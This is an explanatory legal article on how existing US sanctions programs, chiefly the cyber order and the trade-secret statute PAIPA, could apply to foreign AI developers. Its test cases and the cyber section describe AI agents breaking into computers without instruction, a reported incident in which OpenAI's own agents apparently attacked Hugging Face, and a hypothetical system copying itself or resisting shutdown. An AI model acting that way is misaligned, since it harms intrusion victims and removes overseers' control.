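# Which existing US sanctions programs could reach a foreign AI developer

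## What does the law require before a foreign company can be sanctioned?

US economic sanctions are legal orders that cut a foreign person, company or government off from American property and American business partners. Most of them rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the President block property and prohibit transactions after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most of the programs that Presidents have created under IEEPA. Their targets have included hostile governments, terrorists, drug traffickers and computer hackers.

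In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions on Chinese makers of open-weight models remained possible, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), a law firm's weekly bulletin. Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Bessent presented the sanctions as a deterrent to distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. In October, the State Department sanctioned five entities tied to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a San Francisco jury had convicted in January of stealing the company's AI trade secrets.

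Officials can sanction a foreign company only if it falls under an existing sanctions program, or if the President or Congress creates a new one that covers it. Their belief that the company is dangerous is not enough by itself.

### From a threat to a listing

Most of the requirements come from two statutes. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs how a President declares, renews and ends an emergency, and IEEPA grants the economic powers a President can use during one. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a Congressional Research Service report, traces both laws to the findings of congressional committees in the 1970s. The committees found that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than forty years, and that Presidents had used a 1917 law on trading with wartime enemies to regulate commerce in peacetime. Congress wrote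 the two statutes to limit this use of emergency powers.

IEEPA first requires an "unusual and extraordinary" threat that comes wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States and endangers national security, foreign policy or the economy. The law does not define "unusual and extraordinary", so in practice the President decides what qualifies.

The President then publishes the declaration in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, sends it to Congress and names the statutes he intends to use. IEEPA also requires him to send Congress a report explaining the circumstances, why they amount to such a threat, what he will do about it, why those steps are necessary, and which countries they affect. He must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and report again every six months. Each declaration covers only the threat it describes, so a new threat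 needs a new declaration.

An emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it. The oldest one still in force dates from the Tehran hostage crisis of November 1979. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) extended it for another year on 3 November 2026, on the grounds that relations with Iran are still not normal and that the 1981 settlement agreements are still being carried out.

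The third step is an executive order, a written directive from the President that has legal force when a statute authorizes it. The same order often declares the emergency and imposes the sanctions. The President can name the first targets in an annex. The order also sets designation criteria, meaning the conduct, status or relationship that makes a person sanctionable, and makes a cabinet department responsible for identifying the people who meet them.

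Treasury must then make a finding about a particular company. In its published answers on the program against malicious cyber activity, OFAC says it works with other agencies to identify people and companies whose conduct meets the executive order's criteria. The order requires the Treasury Secretary to consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of State. Treasury makes the finding based on its own file, without a trial or a judge's advance approval.

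Finally, OFAC adds the company to its list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN List), which banks and other businesses search before they deal with a foreign customer.

Executive Order 12978 followed all of these steps. In October 1995 President Clinton declared an emergency over drug traffickers centered in Colombia, named the first targets in an annex, and told the Treasury Secretary to add others after consulting the same two officials. President Trump renewed the emergency in October 2025.

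### Conduct, status and relationship

Who can be put on the sanctions list depends mostly on the wording of the criteria. The Colombian order, for example, applied to foreign persons whom Treasury found "to play a significant role in international narcotics trafficking centered in Colombia". This criterion is based on conduct, so officials had to show what the person did and that the role was significant.

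Conduct criteria usually require past conduct, but they can also cover the risk of future conduct. A 2001 order on the Western Balkans, reproduced by Casey and colleagues, allowed Treasury to designate people who had committed acts of violence or who posed "a significant risk of committing" them. Drafters could use this order as a precedent for criteria that apply before harm occurs.

Status criteria require no wrongdoing by the company. They depend only on whether it belongs to a particular government or sector. President Carter's first Iran order blocked all property of the Government of Iran, regardless of what any given ministry had done. Some later orders apply the same idea to parts of an economy, as Executive Order 13902 does to key sectors of Iran's. Under such an order, Treasury can make a sector determination, a finding that opens a whole sector to designation. After that, a company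 can be designated just for operating in the sector. This may be the easiest criterion for a foreign AI developer to meet, provided that an order covers its country and sector.

Relationship criteria depend on ties to someone already listed. Under the Colombian order, Treasury could designate anyone who materially helped a listed person's drug trafficking, including by providing "financial or technological support", goods or services. It could also designate anyone owned or controlled by a listed person, or acting on that person's behalf. Most later orders contain some version of both criteria, and lawyers usually call the first "material support".

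A company can therefore be sanctioned for serving certain customers. In October 2026, Steptoe reports, Treasury sanctioned Karnakis and Karnakis, a law firm with offices in Panama and Greece, under the Iran order just mentioned. Treasury alleged that the firm had helped set up and manage corporate structures for operators of the "shadow fleet", the ships that move Iranian oil despite sanctions. An AI developer that supplied a model to a sanctioned hacking group would face much the same risk, even if it did no hacking itself.

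### What blocking does

Blocking freezes any property in which the listed company has an interest, if the property is in the United States or held by a US person. A US person is an American citizen or permanent resident, a company organised under US law, or anyone physically in the country. The company keeps its title but cannot sell, move or use what it owns. The government can confiscate property outright only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and Casey and colleagues know of one use of this power, against Iraqi state assets in 2003. US persons may no longer deal with the company either, so a listed AI developer would lose its American cloud provider, customers and investors, and in practice most of its dollar payments, since those pass through US banks. The ban also covers entities that listed persons own, even if those entities are not listed themselves, and OFAC's usual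 threshold is 50 percent ownership. OFAC can license exceptions, and it gave clients and suppliers of Karnakis and Karnakis until 20 November 2026 to wind down their dealings with the company. Breaking the rules deliberately can bring a fine of up to $1 million and twenty years in prison. Since 2001 the government has also been able to freeze property while it is still investigating, before it reaches any finding.

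### How many emergencies are in force

Casey and colleagues counted 69 emergencies that Presidents had declared under IEEPA from 1977 to 15 January 2024. Of these, 39 were still in force on that date, as were three emergencies that did not involve IEEPA.

The number has since risen. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations of every kind up to late June 2026. It shows 47 of them as declared or renewed within the previous twelve months and marks three of those as not involving IEEPA. One more emergency was declared in August, which makes 48 in force, about 45 of them under IEEPA. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, an undated newsletter piece, gives the same total.

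The figure is approximate. It assumes that the White House renewed every emergency that fell due after June, as it did with Iran. It also leaves out a few declarations for which the Brennan Center shows no renewal, including three from February 2025 that President Trump used to put tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, and Trump ended the duties. But he stressed that the underlying emergencies remained in effect, according to the National Law Review's *Post-SCOTUS Tariff Reset* (2026). If they are still in effect, the total is slightly above fifty.

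The early emergencies on the list each concerned a particular country. Since 1990 Presidents have also declared emergencies over types of activity anywhere in the world. The programs on weapons proliferation, malicious cyber activity and human rights abuse are all of this kind, so a developer in any foreign country could in principle fall under one of them. The programs on Russia and on China's military companies have a narrower geographic focus, but their effects are not always narrower.

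Emergencies under IEEPA last more than nine years on average, and as of January 2024 none had ended without the President's assent. The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a resolution that did not need the President's signature. A 1983 Supreme Court decision made that procedure unconstitutional, and Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the President can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end an emergency at the southern border, but the President vetoed the resolution and Congress lacked the two-thirds majority to override him. The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks", in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026).

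That seems a fair description of how easily a President can declare and continue an emergency. It is less accurate about the later step, when officials have to find that a named company meets written criteria.

### Four routes to a sanction

A government that wants to sanction a foreign AI developer has four ways to go about it.

| Route | What must exist first | Who acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
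| Designation under an existing order | An emergency in force and criteria that fit the company | Treasury or State | Karnakis and Karnakis, October 2026 |
| New order under an existing emergency | An emergency over the same threat | The President | Amendments to the 2015 cyber order |
| New emergency | A foreign threat that no declaration covers | The President | Electric grid equipment, August 2026 |
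| Statute that lends IEEPA powers | An Act of Congress that describes the target | The President, usually through State or Treasury | Five entities tied to Linwei Ding, October 2026 |

Designation is the usual way to sanction a foreign company, and officials can use it without a new decision from the President. The drawback is that they must apply existing criteria, which were often written for quite different targets.

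A President who finds the list of sanctionable acts too narrow can rewrite it under the same national emergency. Obama declared the cyber emergency in an April 2015 executive order and amended the order in December 2016. His successors have amended it several times since, most recently in June 2025.

The most recent model for a new emergency is the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), which Trump signed on 26 August. According to NDTV Profit's *Trump Declares National Emergency, Bans Use Of Foreign Equipment* (2026), the order invokes both statutes, names no country, generally prohibits or sets conditions on the purchase and installation of certain foreign-made grid equipment, and leaves the Energy Secretary to write the detailed rules. So the president can use an IEEPA emergency to ban a class of transactions without freezing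 any named company's assets. Trump had already declared an emergency over the same subject in May 2020, and the Brennan Center found no sign that anyone formally renewed or ended it.

The fourth route requires no emergency declaration. Congress can define a category of wrongdoer in a statute and authorise or order the President to use IEEPA's blocking powers against anyone who fits it. Congress first did this in 1986, when it waived the emergency requirement to help Haiti recover assets that its former ruler Jean-Claude Duvalier had allegedly stolen. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) is another such statute. It provides for sanctions on foreign persons involved in significant theft of US trade secrets, and the State Department used it against the entities tied to Ding.

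### Measures that are not sanctions

Several restrictions on foreign AI companies are not sanctions, though the press calls them that. None of the following three freezes a company's property or imposes a general ban on Americans dealing with it.

- The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US goods or technology, which makes it an export control.
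- The Homeland Security order of October 2026 on DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, removes its products, and AI tools built on its open-source code, from federal civilian computer systems and purchasing, so it governs what the government and its suppliers use.
- The Commerce rule of November 2026 on remote access to advanced US chips, as the Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* reports, makes overseas data centers that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba identify their end users, and adds licensing requirements for chip sales to five other countries.

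The boundary between sanctions and export controls has not always been this clear. When the old export control statute lapsed, Presidents kept its regulations in force by declaring emergencies under IEEPA, and the emergency declared in August 2001 was still being renewed in 2025.

### Five test cases

The programs differ in what they can reach, which is easiest to see by applying each one to the same five hypothetical companies. All five are based outside the United States and owned by private shareholders, none of whom is on any sanctions list. Each has something that a sanctions order could block, such as an American cloud contract or a dollar account. The examples leave nationality open because a Russian or Chinese company can meet status criteria that a Brazilian one cannot.

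In the *intrusion case*, a developer's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) break into computers in the United States and take data. Someone at the company may or may not have told the agents to do this. A human hacker's intentions are usually plain from his actions, but the company's intentions may not be clear from what its agents did.

The developer in the *copying case* built its model by distillation. It sent millions of questions to an American company's model, against that company's terms of use, and trained its own model on the answers. Unlike in Ding's case, nobody took confidential files from the company.

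In the *weapons case*, the developer publishes an open-weight model, and people with no training in biology use it to make a biological weapon. The developer has never met them, took no money from them and did not want this to happen. It cannot take the model back because copies are on computers all over the world.

In the *surveillance case*, a developer makes an ordinary sale of AI to a foreign security service. The system finds dissidents by searching camera footage and private messages, and the police then detain the people it identifies. The company knows its customer and has a good idea of why the customer wants the system.

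The remaining case is *loss of control*, in which a developer's system may escape its control, for example by copying itself to computers the company doesn't run or by resisting being switched off. None of this has happened. The company hasn't broken into anything, copied anyone, armed anyone or sold to secret police, and its managers may sincerely believe that their precautions are good enough. Treasury therefore couldn't sanction it under a conduct criterion written for past acts. To sanction the company for the danger itself, Treasury would need an order with wording closer to the "significant risk" in the Balkans order. Otherwise, it would have to look for a ground in the company's sector, government or customers.

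## Can the cyber program reach a developer whose AI breaks into computers?

Treasury can use the cyber program against a foreign developer that orders a break-in or knowingly equips the people who carry it out. It is less clear whether the program covers a developer whose AI agents break in without being told to. The main criteria don't rule out sanctions for carelessness, but Treasury has said it targets deliberate conduct, and it has so far used the program against hackers and the companies that serve them.

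### The criteria after three amendments

The program is based on Executive Order 13694, issued on 1 April 2015. In it, President Obama (2015) declared an emergency over the growing number and severity of malicious "cyber-enabled activities" that originate abroad or are directed from there. OFAC's *Cyber-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2022) define these activities to include any act done mainly through, or made easier by, computers or other electronic devices. A computer break-in fits that definition whether an AI agent or a human hacker carries it out.

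Three later orders changed who can be listed. Obama's *Executive Order 13757* (2017), signed in late December 2016, made election interference a ground for sanctions. It also named nine Russian targets in an annex, including the military intelligence agency GRU and the security service FSB.

Biden's *Executive Order 14144* (2025), signed four days before he left office, replaced the whole list of criteria. In the White House's *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025), he told Congress that the threat was growing and now included ransomware, unauthorised access to critical infrastructure and hacking to evade sanctions.

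The new text is easier to use. The 2015 text required most of the harms, and the resulting threat to the United States, to be "significant". Biden removed that word from the list of harms and from the main threat requirement. He also replaced "purpose or effect", so an activity now qualifies if its purpose is to cause a listed harm or if it "involves" one. Under both the old and new wording, an activity can qualify even if nobody intended the harm.

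President Trump made the latest change in June 2025. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14306* (2025) replaced "any person" with "any foreign person" in both provisions that Treasury uses to make designations. A foreign person is anyone who isn't a US person, so Treasury can no longer apply these criteria to an American developer, whatever its agents do. The change doesn't help a foreign developer. Treasury couldn't use the criteria to list the developer's American subsidiary, but listing the parent would usually freeze the subsidiary's property under the 50 percent ownership rule.

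OFAC lists no later amendment on its program page. Trump last renewed the emergency on 24 March 2026, and the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) extends it for a year beyond 1 April 2026.

Under the main criterion, an activity must have the purpose of causing one of six harms, or involve one.

| Harm covered now | What changed |
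|---|---|
| Harming a computer or network that supports critical infrastructure, or compromising the services it provides | Since 2015; a compromise of services once had to be significant |
| Compromising the services of a critical infrastructure organisation | Since 2015; once had to be significant |
| Disrupting the availability of a computer or network, or compromising the integrity of stored information | Since 2015 for significant disruptions; integrity added in January 2025 |
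| Misappropriating money, intellectual property, confidential business information, personal identifiers or financial information for commercial advantage or private gain | Since 2015, but limited to trade secrets where it now covers intellectual property and confidential business information |
| Tampering with or misappropriating information in a way that interferes with elections | Added in December 2016 |
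| Ransomware attacks on the United States, its allies and partners, or their people and companies | Added in January 2025 |

The critical infrastructure sectors come from a 2013 presidential directive and include energy, finance, health care, communications and information technology.

To support a designation, an activity that causes one of these harms must also originate outside the United States, or be directed by people outside it, "in whole or in substantial part". It must be reasonably likely to result in a threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability, or have materially contributed to one. The foreign person must be "responsible for or complicit in" the activity, or have engaged in it, directly or indirectly.

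Treasury can also list a foreign person who:

- engages in activities related to gaining, or trying to gain, unauthorised access to a computer belonging to the United States, an ally or partner, or their people and companies, if the resulting threat to the United States is "significant";
- receives or uses stolen money or information for gain, knowing that someone took it by cyber means;
- gives material support, goods or services to any of the conduct described so far, or to a person already listed under the order;
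- belongs to, or acts for, a listed person or someone who engaged in the conduct;
- attempts any of these things; or
- is or was a leader, senior executive or director of a company that Treasury has listed or that engaged in the conduct.

The access criterion, which Biden added, may be the best fit for the intrusion case. The developer's agents take data, but they don't shut down a hospital or demand a ransom. Taking data counts as a listed harm only if done for commercial advantage or private gain, and an agent might take it as a step towards finishing some task. The access criterion requires no such motive, but it still contains the word "significant", so a minor break-in might not qualify.

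### The companies that Treasury has sanctioned

On 3 January 2025, Treasury sanctioned Integrity Technology Group, a publicly traded cybersecurity company in Beijing, over break-ins by Flax Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials attribute to the Chinese state. According to Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Technology Company for Support to Malicious Cyber Group*, the hackers used infrastructure tied to the company against several victims between summer 2022 and autumn 2023, and routinely exchanged information with the company. In summer 2023, they compromised servers and workstations at an organisation in California.

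Treasury didn't rely on the material support criterion, although Integrity's conduct sounds like material support. In its formal notice, OFAC (2025) found the company responsible for, complicit in or engaged in activity that harmed computers supporting critical infrastructure. Treasury's public account doesn't accuse Integrity's own staff of breaking into anything. An FBI advisory had described the company's role the previous September, and officials may have had evidence that they didn't publish. Still, on the public facts, Treasury treated a company as a participant in the hacking when the hackers had used its infrastructure. Integrity called the accusations baseless, according to Alston & Bird's *OFAC Announces Sanctions Against Chinese-Based Cybersecurity Company*.

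Two weeks later, and one day after Biden rewrote the criteria, Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology. *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (U.S. Treasury, 2025) alleges that the company had "direct involvement" in the Salt Typhoon break-ins at major American telephone and internet companies, and strong ties to China's Ministry of State Security. It doesn't identify any product or service that the company supplied. Treasury cited the same critical infrastructure harm as for Integrity, now without the word "significant". On the same day, it used the new access criterion against Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai hacker whom it linked to a compromise of its own network.

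Treasury has also sanctioned companies that sell services and tools to hackers. It sanctioned Aeza Group, a "bulletproof" hosting provider that rents servers to criminals and ignores complaints about them, along with four of the group's leaders. In July 2026 it listed 1VPNS, which sold ransomware groups and other cybercriminals a service for hiding their internet connections, according to Global Sanctions' *US adds 3 to cyber sanctions list* (2026). It also listed a man who sold "cryptors", tools that disguise malware as safe software. Treasury has used the order against companies that sell to governments too. In March 2024 it sanctioned the Intellexa consortium, which sold the Predator spyware. In February 2026 it sanctioned Operation Zero, a Russian broker of hacking tools, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*.

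None of these designations concerned an AI model. Treasury did mention AI in October 2026, when it sanctioned IT workers, their managers and Russian financial intermediaries involved in a North Korean scheme to place workers in American companies under false identities. dpa-AFX's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators Of NKorean IT Worker Fraud Targeting US Businesses* reports that the networks had used AI tools to generate and move money. Treasury didn't accuse the tools' developers of wrongdoing.

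OFAC has no separate sanctions regime for AI, as Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And OFAC Sanctions* (2026) points out, and its existing rules generally apply regardless of the technology involved. A foreign AI developer would therefore face the same criteria as a hosting company or a seller of malware tools.

### If the developer ordered the intrusion

Suppose the developer's managers told its agents to break into an American company and copy its files. The developer is a foreign person, and it engaged in the break-in just as it would have by hiring human hackers. It doesn't matter much where the agents ran. Even if they ran on rented servers in Virginia, it is enough under the order that people outside the United States directed them.

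The copying probably also counts as a listed harm, because a company that steals business files usually wants a commercial advantage. If the company had another motive, Treasury could use the access criterion instead.

The last element is a threat to the United States. This was easy to show for Salt Typhoon, whose victims ran national communications networks. It would be harder to show that the theft of one retailer's customer list threatens the whole country. But "economic health" is a broad phrase, and for theft Treasury no longer has to show that the threat is significant. Treasury could also combine many small thefts, which seems a natural way to describe what a large number of agents might do.

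The order covers attempts, so the agents wouldn't have to succeed. Treasury could also list the chief executive personally, including one who has since left the company.

### If the developer sold the model to intruders

Here the developer breaks into nothing. It sells access to a model, knowing that the customer will use it to hack American companies.

Complicity would be one of Treasury's two grounds. The regulations don't define "complicit in", but in ordinary English it means knowing involvement in someone else's wrongdoing, which describes this developer well. The Integrity designation suggests Treasury would be willing to use the main criterion against a supplier.

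The other ground, support, is probably the safer one. The regulations define financial, material or technological support to include any property, "tangible or intangible", so a copy of the model would count. Access to a model over the internet is a service, and the order covers services too. If the hackers used the model for the break-in, it supported the break-in, so the developer couldn't escape by arguing that the model is software that writes code, with no more connection to the crime than a word processor.

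The support criterion doesn't mention knowledge. Read literally, it would cover a developer with ten million customers if one of them turned out to be a ransomware group, and it would also cover the group's electricity supplier. Treasury hasn't used the order that way in the cases above. 1VPNS and Aeza had criminal customers, and officials took an interest in both because of those customers.

The developer's knowledge isn't formally required, but Treasury's decision to act is likely to depend on it. The most useful evidence would be that the developer kept serving the hackers after someone complained, or removed the model's safeguards at the hackers' request. A developer that closed the account promptly would have a good defense against a charge of complicity and a reasonable one against a charge of support.

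Once the customer is on the SDN List under this order, any goods or services the developer provides to it can justify a designation, even if the customer uses the model only to translate its invoices.

### If the agents acted without instruction

The American company OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A foreign developer in the same position would say that it didn't order, know about or want the break-in.

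Treasury can't sanction the AI agents themselves, because the order defines a "person" as an individual or an organisation. Officials would instead have to show that the company's connection to the break-in fits one of three phrases in the order, none of which the regulations define.

"Complicit in" is the hardest to satisfy, since it implies the company knew. "Engaged in" is arguable, because the company's software did the breaking in, perhaps while running on the company's own servers, and the order covers indirect conduct. But it is odd to say a company engaged in an activity that nobody there chose. "Responsible for" fits better, because people commonly hold a company responsible for what its product does, or for an accident at its factory, without supposing the managers intended it.

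If negligence is enough, it is probably because of those two words. The rest of the text gives some support to that reading. The criterion on stolen information applies only to people "knowing" that someone had misappropriated it, while the main criterion has no such word. Congress also included a knowledge requirement in a 2017 statute on Russian cyber activity, which OFAC enforces through the same regulations and which applies to anyone who "knowingly" undermines cybersecurity on Moscow's behalf. Both examples suggest that drafters wrote in a knowledge requirement when they wanted one. Treasury also says the goal of sanctions is to change behaviour, and a careless developer's behaviour might need changing as much as a criminal's.

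There are also good arguments that the program doesn't cover accidental break-ins. Obama declared the emergency over "malicious" activity, and an accident isn't malicious. OFAC says in its published answers on the program that malicious activities include "deliberate activities" such as unauthorised access or getting around a firewall, and that the sanctions aren't aimed at the unwitting owners of compromised computers. These answers predate the 2025 amendments, and the word "include" means that other activities could count too. Still, the answers describe intentional conduct, and they are the best public evidence of how Treasury understands its own program.

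The developer is only partly like the unwitting owner of a hacked computer, who is a victim. The developer built the agents, set them running and hoped to profit from them, and no outsider hijacked them.

OFAC's assurances about security testing wouldn't help much either. They cover penetration testing, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, and work on systems that the experts own or have permission to manage. A developer whose agents left a test and entered a stranger's network had no permission to access that network.

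Another difficulty arises if the agents ran on American cloud servers and no manager ordered the break-in. An order would mean that people abroad directed it. Without one, the company can argue that nobody abroad directed the break-in and that it originated in an American data center. Treasury would reply that staff abroad built and launched the agents, so the activity began abroad in substantial part. That argument is probably right, but the criteria weren't written with this situation in mind.

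A single careless accident seems a weak basis for a designation. The text may permit one, but Treasury would have to depart from its published guidance and would have no close precedent among the designations described above. But much would depend on the damage. If the agents had disabled a power grid, officials would be under pressure to read "responsible for" as broadly as they could.

A developer that knows its agents break into computers, and runs them again without fixing the problem, cannot call a second accident unexpected. It is responsible in a stronger sense than it was for the first, and arguably complicit. A formal warning from US officials would have a similar effect, because the developer could no longer claim ignorance.

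Officials may not know whether anyone ordered the break-in, because the company would hold most of the agents' instructions and the records of what they did. Treasury could freeze the company's American property while it investigated. The cyber regulations provide a special tag on the SDN List for such freezes, so banks would see that the investigation was still open. The freeze would give the developer a strong reason to hand over its records, although they might show that someone had given the order.

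### Is publishing a capable model enough?

A developer might publish an open-weight model that is very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, but have no customers to vet and run no agents. Whether Treasury could sanction the developer for the publication alone depends on how broadly one reads the support criterion.

The broad reading has some basis. Hackers will download the model, and some will use it against American targets. The developer will then have provided technology that supported their break-ins, and the criterion doesn't require the developer to have known who they were. Treasury has sanctioned a man for selling cryptors, even though other people carried out the attacks. The order also covers activities that are "reasonably likely" to result in a threat, which seems to let Treasury act before a threat results.

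That last point rests on a misreading. "Reasonably likely" describes the link between a cyber activity and the threat that follows from it, not the chance that somebody will carry out the activity. Treasury needn't wait for a blackout before sanctioning hackers who get into a power company's network, but there has to be a break-in or at least an attempt. The cyber order has no counterpart to the "significant risk" wording in the Balkans order.

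The support criterion has the same limit, because it requires either an activity to support or a listed person to receive the help. There is no activity until someone uses the model for an intrusion. Anyone who publishes software for the whole world makes it available to every hacker on the SDN List. Counting that as help to a listed person would be too broad, because Treasury could then sanction almost any foreign publisher of free software. OFAC has said that it doesn't mean to interfere with legitimate academic or business activity online.

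The narrower reading is therefore better. The order covers what people do with computers, and a dangerous capability isn't enough on its own. But this gives the publisher only limited protection, because once hackers have used the model in a serious attack, Treasury could argue that the developer supported that attack. Its case would still be weak if the developer had published a general-purpose model, since the same skill at finding flaws helps the people who repair them. The case would be much stronger if the developer had trained the model for break-ins and advertised it to criminals, because the developer would then have been selling much the same thing as the man with the cryptors.

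## Is copying an American AI model grounds for sanctions?

Whether copying an American AI model is grounds for sanctions depends on what the copier took. The State Department can sanction a foreign company that profits from an American developer's stolen files, and in October 2026 it sanctioned a Chinese start-up whose founder had taken such files from Google. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is harder to punish because the copier sees only the answers the American company gives its customers. Officials would have to identify a secret the copier took or a computer it had no right to use.

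An AI developer keeps its source code, its system designs and the trained parameters of its closed models on private computers. Someone who steals them may be able to run or rebuild the models. A company that distils a model sees none of these, because it uses the same interface as other customers. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and nobody objects. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

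### What the trade-secret law requires

The *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (PAIPA) (U.S. Congress, 2023), which became law on 5 January 2023, requires the President to report to Congress at least once a year on foreign persons involved in the theft of American trade secrets. The President must then sanction anyone identified in the latest report, whereas the cyber order leaves that choice to Treasury. But the President decides whom to identify, which weakens this requirement. The government first used the law more than three years after it was enacted.

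To identify a company as a thief or a beneficiary, the President must find that it "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" the theft. Under PAIPA, "knowingly" includes cases where the company should have known. A developer that bought a rival's source code from a stranger couldn't defend itself by saying it hadn't asked where the code came from. The comma after "engaged in" leaves some doubt about whether "knowingly" also applies to a company that only benefitted.

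Sanctions under PAIPA also require a "significant theft of trade secrets" belonging to a US person. The act defines neither "significant" nor "theft", but it uses the federal criminal code's definition of a trade secret. Information qualifies if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The theft must have happened on or after 5 January 2023.

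Finally, the theft must be reasonably likely to result in a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability, or have materially contributed to one.

The President can also identify anyone who gave significant support to the theft, any entity that the thief or supporter owns or controls, and the chief executive and directors of a company he has identified. He doesn't have to show that the chief executive or directors knew about the theft, although his report must assess whether they took part.

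A company that he identifies must face at least five of twelve sanctions. The menu includes:

- blocking its property;
- putting it on the Entity List;
- stopping American banks from lending it more than $10 million in a year;
- prohibiting its foreign exchange dealings and bank transfers within US jurisdiction;
- barring Americans from buying significant amounts of its shares or debt; and
- refusing visas to its senior officers.

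Other items, such as US opposition to loans from international development banks, would matter little to most start-ups. The President could therefore pick five fairly mild sanctions without blocking a company's property. For individuals, however, he must block their property, and the law bars them from the United States. In either case, he can waive the sanctions if he decides that this is in the national interest and tells Congress why within 15 days. The law expires on 5 January 2030.

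PAIPA doesn't state whether the President must first declare a national emergency. It lets him use sections 203 and 205 of IEEPA, which cover blocking property and issuing regulations, but doesn't mention the sections that require a declaration. The natural reading is that he doesn't have to declare one, because Congress described the threat itself and gave him the powers to deal with it. A sanctioned company could argue that Congress waived the emergency requirement for Haiti in 1986 and could have done so here. The government seems to have adopted the natural reading. Mr. Sanctions' blog post *October 19, 2026* (2026) reproduces OFAC's entries for the companies tied to Ding, which list PAIPA as the only sanctions program.

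### How it differs from the cyber order

The cyber order has its own criterion for theft, and many thefts of AI technology could fall under both.

| | PAIPA | Theft criterion in the cyber order |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief took | Trade secrets | Money, intellectual property, confidential business information, or personal or financial details |
| Method | Any | Mainly through computers, or with their help |
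| Place | Anywhere | Wholly or substantially from abroad, or directed from there |
| Knowledge | The company knew or should have known | No stated requirement |
| Motive | No stated requirement | Commercial advantage or private gain |
| Threat to the United States | Significant | Any threat to the same four interests |
| Result | At least five sanctions from the menu | Blocking |

The cyber order covers more kinds of information and requires less proof of the company's state of mind. PAIPA is more useful against an employee who copies files in California and later uses them abroad, because officials don't have to show that the theft began overseas or that anyone there directed it.

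### Operation Zero

The government first used PAIPA on 24 February 2026, against Operation Zero, a Russian broker of hacking tools. The U.S. State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates For Theft* (2026) describes how Peter Williams, an Australian, stole eight zero-day exploits (techniques for attacking software flaws that have no patch) from his employer, an American defense contractor, between 2022 and 2025. The contractor meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies, but Williams sold them to Operation Zero for $1.3 million in cryptocurrency.

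State sanctioned the broker, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and a company he had set up in the United Arab Emirates. On the same day, Treasury listed all three under the cyber order, along with four associates. OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026) lists the five PAIPA sanctions on the two companies: blocking, a limit on bank loans, and bans on foreign exchange, bank transfers, and American investment.

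As the title of King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) suggests, the government punished Operation Zero for dealing in trade secrets that someone else had stolen. The company hadn't broken into the contractor's network itself. A foreign AI developer that bought an American model's parameters from a disloyal employee would be in much the same position.

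### Ding, Zhisuan and an investor

According to evidence at his trial, Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023 (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. Prosecutors said he had told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

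On 29 January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Both offences involve stealing a trade secret, but economic espionage is intended to benefit a foreign power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024). The judge later dismissed the espionage counts, but the theft convictions stand. The judge found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, according to 72news.ru's *США ввели санкции против пяти китайских компаний из-за кражи секретов Google* (2026), a Russian news item that cites the South China Morning Post.

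In September the judge sentenced him to 12 months in prison, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) gives the sentence as "just under a year". The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts.

The dismissal didn't prevent sanctions, because PAIPA doesn't require a link to a foreign government. On 19 October 2026, State found that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft on or after 5 January 2023. Much of Ding's copying came before that date, so State must have relied on the uploads in early 2023, the December download, or both. It could easily have shown that Zhisuan knew about the theft, since Ding was its chief executive.

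State didn't sanction Ding himself, possibly because PAIPA applies only to foreign persons and treats anyone in the United States as a US person.

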